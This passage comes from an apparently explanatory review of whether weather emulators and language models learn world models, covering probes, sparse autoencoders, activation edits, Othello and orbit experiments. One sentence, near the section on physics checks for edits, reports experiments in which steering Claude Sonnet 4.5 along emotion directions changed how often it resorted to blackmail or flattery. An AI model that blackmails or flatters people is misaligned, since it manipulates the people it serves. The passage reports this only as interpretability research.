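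The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with emulators that apply what they learn in one place to another, as FourCastNet did with strong cyclones in different oceans. Emulators most likely combine shared rules with local ones, and they fail the rotation test if any important local rule is wrong for the new location. Relying on local rules is a serious fault in a model of future climate, because melting ice and warming seas will also change local conditions.

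### Warmer seas and more carbon dioxide

Some climate emulators receive outside influences as inputs, but their failures show that this isn't enough for them to learn each influence's separate effect. Suppose the temperature over land rises by $S + C$, where $S$ is the warming of the sea and $C$ is the direct effect of extra carbon dioxide. If $S$ and $C$ were always equal in the training data, a network could fit the data perfectly with $S + C$, $2S$ or $2C$. If someone then warms the sea by 4 degrees and leaves carbon dioxide unchanged, the three rules give 4, 8 and 0 degrees of warming over land. The first is correct, but the training data provides no basis for choosing it over the other two.

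In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) attribute failures of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) to this problem. In work published in 2025, one version of ACE predicted that land would cool when the sea warmed uniformly. When researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in another version, everything except the ocean temperature jumped almost at once to the climate of a planet fully adjusted to the higher level, which violated conservation of energy. This version had done well when carbon dioxide rose gradually, because sea temperature and carbon dioxide then stayed roughly in step, as they had in its training data.

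Clark and colleagues fixed this by changing the data. In nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model, they warmed the sea steadily by one degree a year and reset carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between one quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained on a mixture of these simulations and older ones handled both the warmer sea and the abrupt quadrupling accurately, although it had about 25 percent fewer training samples than either earlier version. It also had a new constraint on energy, but the researchers trained versions without the new simulations and found that the simulations were necessary.

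This is an example of Kori and Russo's condition that a model can learn the effect of an action from data in which the action was random. Nobody can randomise carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere, so the data had to come from a simulator, and the emulator inherits the simulator's errors.

Leaving out carbon dioxide removes one shortcut but doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the effect of the sea. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a comparison in which emulators had to reproduce the warming of past decades from sea temperature and sea ice alone. A version of ACE trained on ERA5 failed. NeuralGCM and two other emulators captured most of the trend, so the failure isn't inevitable for models that learn from past weather.

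*WIND* (2026) notes that when researchers start ordinary weather emulators from a warmer atmosphere, the emulators drift back toward the climate of their training data. If an emulator has no input for sea temperature, the researchers have warmed the air without specifying a warmer sea. A real atmosphere that was too warm for the sea beneath it would also cool, so the drift is at least partly correct for warm air over today's oceans. It is an error if the researchers want to simulate a warmer world, where the sea would be warmer too.

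### Altered premises in language

Language models have an advantage over weather emulators when the rules are changed. ERA5 contains no data from a planet with different gravity, but novels, thought experiments and physics exercises describe many such worlds, and their writers usually work out some of the consequences. A user can also tell a language model the new rule in plain words.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as adding numbers in base 9 or judging whether chess openings were legal if knights and bishops swapped starting places. In base 9, 27 plus 65 is 103, because each column carries at nine. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had grasped the new rule. The models often got the altered tasks right, which recitation alone can't explain, but they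 did consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Part of the gap may be due to unfamiliarity, which makes the altered tasks harder for people too. The models tested were far weaker than those of 2026.

Kambhampati's disguised planning problems are the closest match to the rotated planet test. Renaming every object consistently should change only the names in a plan, just as rotating the planet should change only the position of the forecast. Neither test requires an independent simulation to get the right answer.

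Such exact answers exist for arithmetic, chess, computer programs and other subjects with explicit rules. *Zephyrus* (2025) describes a system in which a language model answers what-if questions about the weather by writing code that can run an atmospheric simulator. A correct answer then shows that the model used the tool well, but the physics may come entirely from the simulator.

Most text describes situations that nobody can simulate. Suppose a story has a waiter drop a glass on a stone floor, and a researcher changes the floor to thick carpet. The glass would probably survive, and nobody would need a broom, but the guests might still turn to look and the waiter might still lose his job. People have to decide which continuations make sense, and they will sometimes disagree. They could use a second language model to decide, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

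Checking what should stay the same is easier. The waiter's name should not depend on the floor, just as an edit to the air near Japan should not immediately change the wind in Chile. A program can compare the names in the two versions of the story. But a model that did not respond to the edit at all would pass that check, and noticing that something should have changed requires a judgment about glasses and carpets.

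## What do measurements and edits inside the network show?

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all the activations, but they have no labels such as "wind" or "humidity". GraphCast, for example, has 512 activations at each of the 40,962 points on its internal mesh after each of 16 processing steps.

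A probe is a simple function that researchers fit to read a known quantity from the activations. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{s}$ the estimate. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ on cases where they know the true value, then test the probe on new cases. The probe has to be simple. A powerful one could extract the moves of a game from the activations and work out the board from scratch, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda warns in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

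A probe can only find what someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. A pattern across several activations is often more informative than a single activation. Suppose a storm raises activations A and B by one each, while hot desert air raises A by one and lowers B by one. A alone can't distinguish the two, but the sum of A and B rises by 2 for the storm and doesn't change for the desert air.

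Probes and autoencoders don't show whether the network uses what they measure. Researchers test this with an activation edit, in which they change the activations partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as expected.

### The board inside the Othello network

Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The first network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, and the second's was illegal 5.17 percent of the time. Memorised games can't explain the first network's low error rate, because a network trained without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

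They then fitted probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, misreading at least 20 percent of squares in the trained networks and about 27 percent in a network with random, untrained parameters. A small nonlinear probe misread only 1.7 percent of squares in the random-game network and 9.4 percent in the championship network. It still misread more than 25 percent in the untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board from the moves itself.

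Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without an edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. These figures come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which also explains why the linear probes had failed.

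The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If the mover's discs count as +1 and the opponent's as −1, and black's turn counts as +1 and white's as −1, a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot reproduce that product. When Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, a linear probe read 99.6 percent of squares correctly. They could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding one list of numbers to the activations, with only 0.10 errors per prediction.

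The board explains only part of what the network does. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the moves correctly in these positions, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* likewise found that such networks use the board only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

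Vafa and colleagues tested both of Li and colleagues' Othello networks by examining how they continued games. The network trained on random games recovered the structure of the board, but the one trained on championship games did not, even though a probe could read about 90 percent of the squares from it. Similarly, probes could read a taxi's location from networks that failed after a few detours. It isn't clear whether the championship network failed because it was trained on too few games or because those games had too little variety, as experts avoid most legal moves.

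### Maps of places in language models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of location in Llama-2, a language model from Meta, by fitting linear probes to its activations for place names. The probes explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude among places not used to fit them. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) objects that word statistics may already contain this geographic information, because texts about neighbouring places use similar words.

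To test this, Barenholtz repeated the analysis with word embeddings. These are fixed lists of numbers, calculated from which words tend to appear near each other, and no network processes the name. GloVe has a list for each word. Wikipedia2Vec also has a list for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have separate lists. The table compares them on the same 5,984 places.

| Numbers given to the probe | Variation explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
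|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one list per place | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

The embeddings of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A place's similarity to these words, taken together, provides a lot of information about its longitude, although none of the words states a longitude.

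Llama-2 is clearly more accurate than GloVe, but most of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Predicting the average position of a place's true country explains 96 to 97 percent of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though this was still higher than GloVe's 0.06. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, every probe did worse on it than a guess of the continent's average position would have. The probe should have carried over to the missing continent if Llama-2 had one world map with straight axes, but it might not have if the map were distorted.

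Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word counts alone can produce such maps. They assume that how often two places appear together in text depends only on the distance between them. The embeddings then vary in waves across the map, and a linear probe can combine the waves to recover the coordinates. By the same argument, the embeddings of the months form a circle. The circle remains even without any sentences that mention two months, because many other words also follow the seasons.

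A map of this kind may therefore fail the "learned" condition in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. Llama-2 may still have a better map of its own, as its smaller errors suggest. The objection is weaker for Othello. In tests by Brodjian and colleagues, a linear probe on the list of moves made 79 percent fewer errors than guessing each square's most common state, and a linear probe on the trained network made 97.5 percent fewer.

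### Features inside GraphCast

Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette applied a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. It approximates the activations at each mesh point as

$$v \approx W\alpha + b$$

where $v$ is the list of 512 numbers after the eighth processing step, each column of $W$ is one of 4,096 features, $\alpha$ gives the strength of each feature, and $b$ is a constant. At most 32 of the strengths can differ from zero at any point. They trained the autoencoder on activations from 40 years of weather, about 2.4 billion lists.

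They compared each feature with maps on which volunteers had marked tropical cyclones, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of detections that are correct, and $R$ is the share of cyclone points detected. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, while the best single neuron (one of the original 512 numbers) scored 0.01. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so 0.48 is far better than chance. The feature also followed Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in 2021 as they moved.

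However, a single neuron is a weak baseline. A probe that combined all 512 numbers might also detect cyclones well, since they are visible in the winds and pressures that GraphCast receives. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, the best neuron already scored 0.30. The autoencoder's best feature for blocking, in which a stationary weather pattern holds up the usual eastward movement of storms, scored only 0.1.

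Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice, but they acknowledge that they show only a correlation. A simpler explanation is that the features track season and location, since GraphCast's inputs include the time and the position of each point (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*). A feature that was active in the far north in late winter would follow the ice through the year without estimating it. Comparing the features on the same date in a year with a lot of ice and a year with little could distinguish the two explanations.

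MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data has them. But its most active features mainly marked particular regions, while those from the trained network looked much more like weather. The researchers compared the features by eye and gave no cyclone score for the untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the trained network's score of 0.48 came from training.

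Some features of the trained network were active at particular points of the mesh, whatever the weather there. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and the points from the early divisions have extra long-distance connections. The network evidently represents these points differently from the others, though the air above them is no different.

### Making a hurricane stronger

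To test whether GraphCast uses feature 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette edited it during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida that began just before the storm intensified rapidly. At each of the 40 steps, they multiplied the feature's strength by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5. Larger constants produced stronger winds and lower central pressure, while smaller ones weakened the storm. Ida still followed roughly the same path and weakened over land. Only the largest constant caused runaway, unphysical growth. Other cyclones responded similarly.

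They then checked the edited storms against gradient wind balance, the relation between a cyclone's wind and its pressure. Near the centre, the required pressure gradient grows almost with the square of the wind speed, so a wind 20 percent stronger needs a gradient about 44 percent steeper. An edit that strengthened every part of the storm by 20 percent would therefore break the balance. In the moderately edited forecasts, the wind calculated from the pressure stayed close to the forecast wind. Conservation of mass and hydrostatic balance also largely held.

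MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the feature itself represents a cyclone or whether later layers corrected an unrealistic change. To correct it, those layers would still need to have learned how wind and pressure are related. In that case, the balance between wind and pressure would be evidence about GraphCast as a whole, but not about what feature 3243 represents.

Edits to a heatwave feature were less informative. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) introduced KAN-SAE, a sparse autoencoder in which each feature has its own learned response curve instead of a shared threshold. A feature can then stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply in a heatwave. Applied to SONNY, a small emulator, KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. One KAN-SAE feature peaked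 over western Europe on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave, while the ordinary autoencoder's closest match peaked over the Middle East. Both methods found a feature that located Typhoon Mangkhut to within three degrees.

Adding the heatwave feature to SONNY's activations warmed the one-day forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, and by more than 3 degrees in parts of France and Spain. The pressure pattern higher up also changed, as it does in a real heatwave. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the size of the edit, which Cheon takes as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity. But a proportional effect would be expected from an edit in the last full-width layer, because little of the network remained to process it. The feature may also be specific to Europe, because Cheon searched for features whose average activity was concentrated in one area. Testing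 it on a heatwave in Canada would show whether it represents heatwaves in general.

### Do different emulators represent the weather alike?

Researchers sometimes run a language model's final stage early, to see which next word it would predict after each layer. Beylich and colleagues adapted this method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid. For each layer, they fitted a linear correction that converts its activations into the form the emulator's output stage takes as input. This produced a full weather map from every layer, which they could check against physics.

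All three emulators improved their forecasts with almost every layer, setting large patterns first and adding detail later. Large-scale winds were close to geostrophic balance from the earliest layers. At scales below about 1,000 kilometres, departures from balance shrank by about 30 percent across the layers. Some of the early balance may come from the method, because the fitted correction favours average states and averaging preserves geostrophic balance.

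Craig and colleagues argue that different emulators represent the atmosphere in similar ways. In preliminary results, they compared GraphCast and Aurora at single locations in January 2020, measuring whether cases with similar activations in one network also had similar activations in the other. Two versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 when compared with each other. GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 at middle latitudes in winter. For comparison, other researchers found scores of 0.06 to 0.22 between language models and vision models.

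That comparison favors the emulators, because GraphCast and Aurora receive nearly the same maps and both trained on ERA5, whereas a language model and a vision model receive very different inputs. If two days have similar weather, their activations will probably be similar in both networks, even if neither has learned any dynamics. It would help to know how closely each network's activations match its own raw input on the same measure.

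Craig and colleagues propose that mesh points behave like particles, but this is still a hypothesis. Beylich and colleagues give a simpler reason why emulators make large-scale changes first. Most atmospheric variation is at large scales, so a network can reduce its loss most by getting those right first.

### A state that can be read but not set

Brodjian and colleagues tested whether a network uses whatever a probe can read, as the Othello edits might suggest. They trained the same kind of network on versions of Othello with simpler rules and on versions of Rayworld, in which two discs glide across a flat area. In Rayworld, the network receives only a one-dimensional strip of pixels, as if it were looking at the area from one edge.

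Each network was edited in two ways. The first moved its activations in a direction that a probe associated with the new state. The second overwrote its activations with the output of a function fitted to predict them from the environment's state. An edit scores +1 if the network's prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it still matches the old one. The table gives the better of two probe-based methods.

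| Environment | Share of a simple guess's error removed by a linear probe | Editing along a probe | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 98% | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 95% | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule, no flipping | 99% | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 100% | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 87% | −0.10 | +0.59 |
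| Rayworld with discs that sometimes vanish | 91% | +0.02 | +0.51 |

Probes could read the state in every case, but their accuracy did not predict whether edits would work. The clearest example is the fourth row, where discs are not flipped and the standard placement rule applies. Every game then fills the board with the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe reads the colours perfectly even in an untrained network. The trained network never has to represent colour separately from position, and editing the colour has no useful effect.

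A network may still use the state when an edit fails. In the third row, all the edits failed even though the legal moves still depend on the discs' colours. Overwriting worked, with a score of +0.86, after Brodjian and colleagues fitted the function to a single stage of the game. The network had a usable representation, which apparently changed as the game went on.

In Rayworld, the network seems to predict the next strip of pixels by shifting the recent ones, without working out where the discs are in two dimensions. A probe can calculate the discs' positions from this rough picture, but moving the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the picture. Overwriting works because it supplies a new one. When Brodjian and colleagues made the viewpoint change unpredictably from frame to frame, the network needed a representation that worked for any view. In an eight-pixel version,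 the score for one probe-based method then rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

Emulators resemble Rayworld in that they receive successive pictures of what they have to predict. A probe might find the centre of a storm in an emulator that never uses that information to make its forecast. The Ida edits are therefore stronger evidence than the F1 score of 0.48, because they show that changing feature 3243 changes the forecast.

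Known physics adds relatively little to what probes can show, because most of the quantities it defines are easy to calculate from an emulator's inputs. Sea ice is a more useful target for probes, because satellites measure it independently of the emulator. Physics adds even less to comparisons between emulators, since two networks can make the same mistake.

Physics is most useful for judging edits. An edited forecast of a stronger Hurricane Ida can't be checked against observations, because that storm never happened. MacMillan and Ouellette instead used gradient wind balance to check whether wind and pressure had changed in the right proportion. This check is informative because they chose only which feature to change and by how much, not how wind and pressure would respond. Othello permits a stricter check, because its rules determine exactly which moves should be legal after an edit.

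Edits to language models usually lack such a check. Barenholtz mentions experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, in which edits along directions associated with emotions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. Researchers can count those cases, but they have no equation for how much strengthening the direction for despair should change the rest of a reply.

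## Does what a model has learned carry over to new tasks?

Kepler's laws and Newton's predict nearly the same planetary orbits, but only Newton's give the force on a planet or the path of a cannonball. How easily a network learns a related task may therefore be better evidence of what it has learned than how well it does on its original one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to favour some rules over others when many fit the examples. Unlike the probes in the previous section, this test doesn't use the model's activations.

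Suppose a network has learned to predict the moves (left, right or stay) of a walker who starts at the left end of a row of five squares. Researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, then train the network a little further on 100 walks, each paired with the label of the square where it ends. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. A network that generalises by position will give them the same label, even if neither was among the 100.

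Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and calculated two scores:

$$\text{agreement} = P(\hat{y} = \hat{y}' \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{distinction} = P(\hat{y} \neq \hat{y}' \mid \text{different states})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are the network's labels for two sequences. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They resemble the compression and distinction tests in the taxi study, but measure how a network learns something new rather than how it continues a familiar sequence.

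They tested five network designs on the row of squares and on Othello. The table shows the transformer, the design behind most language models, and the LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after every token.

| Network | Row of squares: agreement | Row of squares: distinction | Othello: agreement | Othello: distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
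| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All five trained designs chose legal moves at least 99 percent of the time in both settings. Yet learning to play Othello did not make the transformer's generalisations depend more on the board, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. This seems to be partly because the networks group boards by their legal moves. The transformer's distinction score was 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. When a network was trained further to draw the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right legal moves.

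Despite these scores, earlier training on moves helped the transformer in a separate test. It learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer without that training. A low score also partly reflects the training recipe, including the number of examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's agreement in Othello was 0.86 and its distinction 0.36; with 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85.

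### Good orbits, bad forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even in new systems. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planets had not moved.

They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they ran a program that searches for a formula relating the predicted forces to the two masses and the distance between them. The right answer is

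$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

The five formulas are the weakest part of this evidence. A formula search returns some formula for any set of bad predictions, and can easily return a different one for a different sample, so finding five formulas doesn't show that the network contains five laws.

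The larger test was also harder than it looks, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data, and the network had to remember them. The "oracle" they compared it with received the masses directly. But the network also failed the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because they scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one.

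The oracle had no built-in law of gravity. It based its predictions on the two most similar cases in the training data, much as an analog forecaster would, and the formula search still recovered Newton's law from them. Even matching stored cases is enough to recover the law once the masses, positions and velocities are available in a usable form.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not explain what they were. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor, although Newton's law was surely in all three models' training text. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa stresses that the team asks only whether AI has progressed from prediction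 to world models so far, not whether it can.

### Continuing a curve or computing a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, each covering about two million kilometres. A network starts training without information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501, so it has to learn how the tokens are arranged in space from examples. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the network's token embeddings, it explained only 86 percent of the variation in position, and the points of a circular orbit came out as scattered clouds. They argue that a network without accurate distances can't compute gravity. However, this network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have made good use of the tokens somehow.

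Replacing the tokens with continuous coordinates removes the need to learn a map but makes rollouts unstable. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

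The repaired network still did not represent forces precisely. To see why, consider the equation of motion for a planet at position $\mathbf{r}$ relative to a star of mass $M$:

$$\frac{d^2\mathbf{r}}{dt^2} = -\frac{GM}{|\mathbf{r}|^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

The left side is the planet's acceleration. Over a short time step, the equation becomes a recipe for the next position:

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM}{|\mathbf{r}(t)|^3}\,\mathbf{r}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

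The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. For example, in units where $GM$ is 1, a planet that is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step of 0.2 earlier would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts it by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which keeps it on a circular orbit.

A network can also get the same answer by working out the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse from many past positions, then continuing along it without computing any force. If something knocks the planet off course, the force rule applies immediately to the new position and velocity, but the old ellipse is wrong, and the network needs several more positions to find the new one.

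The network seemed to use a different method depending on the length of its input. With 100 past positions, linear probes read the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998 and the forces with only about 0.9. With two past positions, they read the forces at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The two-position network was closer to a physicist's equations but made worse long predictions, a pattern also seen in emulators trained on coarser data. The network with the longer input did better because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise.

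However, a network given only two positions has few ways to predict the next one. In the recipe above, simple addition and subtraction of the two positions and the correct next one gives the pull. Much of the probe's success may therefore follow from the task itself, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "emergent" condition is meant to exclude such cases.

Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass. In the original experiment the stars' masses varied tenfold, and two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, so the two-position network could not have predicted those orbits. They also didn't repeat the original test of training the networks further on a few forces. Their experiments are good evidence that design affects which quantities a network represents, but they don't show whether the repaired network would use Newtonian mechanics to learn a new task.

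Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that more than one world model can work when a network has only one narrow task. People, for example, can catch a ball without knowing Newton's equations. Yuan and Liu (2026; a different Liu) give another example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* In suitable units, a planet attracted by gravity and a weight pulled by a spring can follow the same circle at the same speed forever, so nobody could tell from a recording of that circle which force is acting. But if both were released from rest at twice the distance, the spring would pull eight times as hard as gravity. Vafa and colleagues, however, used elliptical orbits of many sizes, which do distinguish gravity from a spring, so a lack of information can't explain their network's failure.

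### Emulators resemble the repaired design

Neither side of this exchange discusses weather emulators. The comparison in the table is an inference from how people build each kind of network.

| | Original orbit network | Repaired orbit network | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 7,000 separate tokens per coordinate | Continuous numbers | Continuous numbers |
| Past states in the input | Up to a whole record of 1,000 observations | Two | Two |
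| Practice with imperfect inputs | None | Random noise | Its own predictions, in rollouts of up to 12 steps |

GraphCast has all three features that Liu and colleagues recommend, though its designers chose them for other reasons. Pangu-Weather takes an even shorter input, just one state. Language models look more like the original orbit network because they use tokens and a long input. But the objection to tokens applies mainly to numbers, since words have no natural order along a line for tokens to break up.

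Weather also has no obvious equivalent of a planet's elliptical orbit. Liu points out that continuing a geometric curve works for planets but fails for chaotic systems, and the atmosphere is chaotic. For an emulator that takes one or two past states as input, training should therefore favor a rule for how the present state changes.

That rule need not be a law of physics. Two positions fix the state of a planet if the star's mass is known, but emulators' training data don't fully fix the state of the atmosphere because, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues emphasise, they leave out small scales and some variables. An emulator may also learn local shortcuts. Over a six-hour step, the air moves and the forces on it change, so an emulator can learn their combined effect without representing any single force. The similar design makes it more plausible that emulators learn dynamics, but only tests on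 emulators themselves can provide evidence that they do.

### New variables from a frozen emulator

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a test in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*. They left all 1.3 billion of Aurora's parameters unchanged. For each new variable, they trained a decoder, a small network with about 300,000 parameters, to turn Aurora's activations into a map of that variable six hours ahead. For comparison, they also retrained all of Aurora with the new variables among its inputs and outputs. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reference maps for 2020, a year they kept out of the training data.

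| New variable | Small decoder | Whole of Aurora retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Potential evaporation (if water were plentiful) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rain and snow | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Runoff from land | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Other decoders predicted eight flows of heat and radiation. Their errors for heat and thermal radiation were close to those of ACE2, a version of the Ai2 Climate Emulator trained on such variables from the start, but their errors for sunlight at the surface were larger. Decoders failed when the answer depended on something other than the air. They missed the spring runoff from melting snow in Siberia's Ob basin and could not predict total water storage, which includes groundwater. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that Aurora's activations encode meaningful physical relationships.

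This is weaker evidence than recovering a law. Potential evaporation depends mostly on wind, temperature and pressure, which are among Aurora's inputs, and a decoder with 300,000 parameters can do some of the calculation itself. Lehmann and colleagues did not train the same decoders on the raw inputs or on an untrained Aurora, so it is unclear how much Aurora's training contributed. The decoders also had 17,000 global maps to learn from, each with about a million points, or fewer for variables that exist only on land. Vafa and colleagues used only 100 examples because a network has to rely on what it has already learned when examples are scarce.

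The correlations also partly reflect geography. The Sahara is drier than the Amazon every day of the year, so a fixed map of average soil moisture might score highly too. A law of evaporation would have to hold in unfamiliar conditions, such as hot, humid air over a normally cold lake.

*Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) includes one of the missing comparisons, for a different network. It compares rainfall forecasts from two networks of nearly the same size and design, one trained on five other weather variables and the other on rainfall alone. On a score for probability forecasts, the first had an error of 5.54 millimetres a day and the second 7.52. This suggests that learning about other variables helped, but the first network was tested on 337 cases and the second on only 118, so the difference may be partly due to the cases. Broad training can also carry a model's biases into new tasks,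 according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*.

### Maps that language models don't use

A network can fail at a new task even when it represents the state correctly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) placed unrelated words in the cells of a grid and gave language models a long random walk through it, written as a list of words. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, with words in neighbouring cells represented similarly. The prompt then gave examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below, and asked for the next case.

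Open models reached only about 40 percent accuracy even on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't too hard for them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if researchers can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

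Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that the prompt was part of the problem. Nine models improved when the prompt included complete worked examples from other grids, with the words in different places. Probes could read the current grid equally well with and without the examples, but erasing the grid from the activations hurt performance more when the examples were present, so the models were probably using it more. Some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. The orbit network might similarly predict forces badly because it fails to use its representation of the planet's state, not because it lacks one.

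### What a matching test would require

The agreement score is nearly useless for an emulator, because two inputs that describe the same state are practically the same input. A better test would compare states that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the same storm over two oceans with equally warm water. As with probes, the quantity to predict should be hard to calculate from the inputs. A good choice would be the heat that condensing water releases in a storm, for which a numerical model can provide the correct values.

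Researchers could train an emulator further on a few dozen moderate storms and test it on much wetter ones. Rival rules must give different answers for the test storms, as Yuan and Liu's example implies. Researchers should also repeat the training with an untrained copy of the emulator, with the raw inputs, and with a simple model that receives the relevant physical variables directly.

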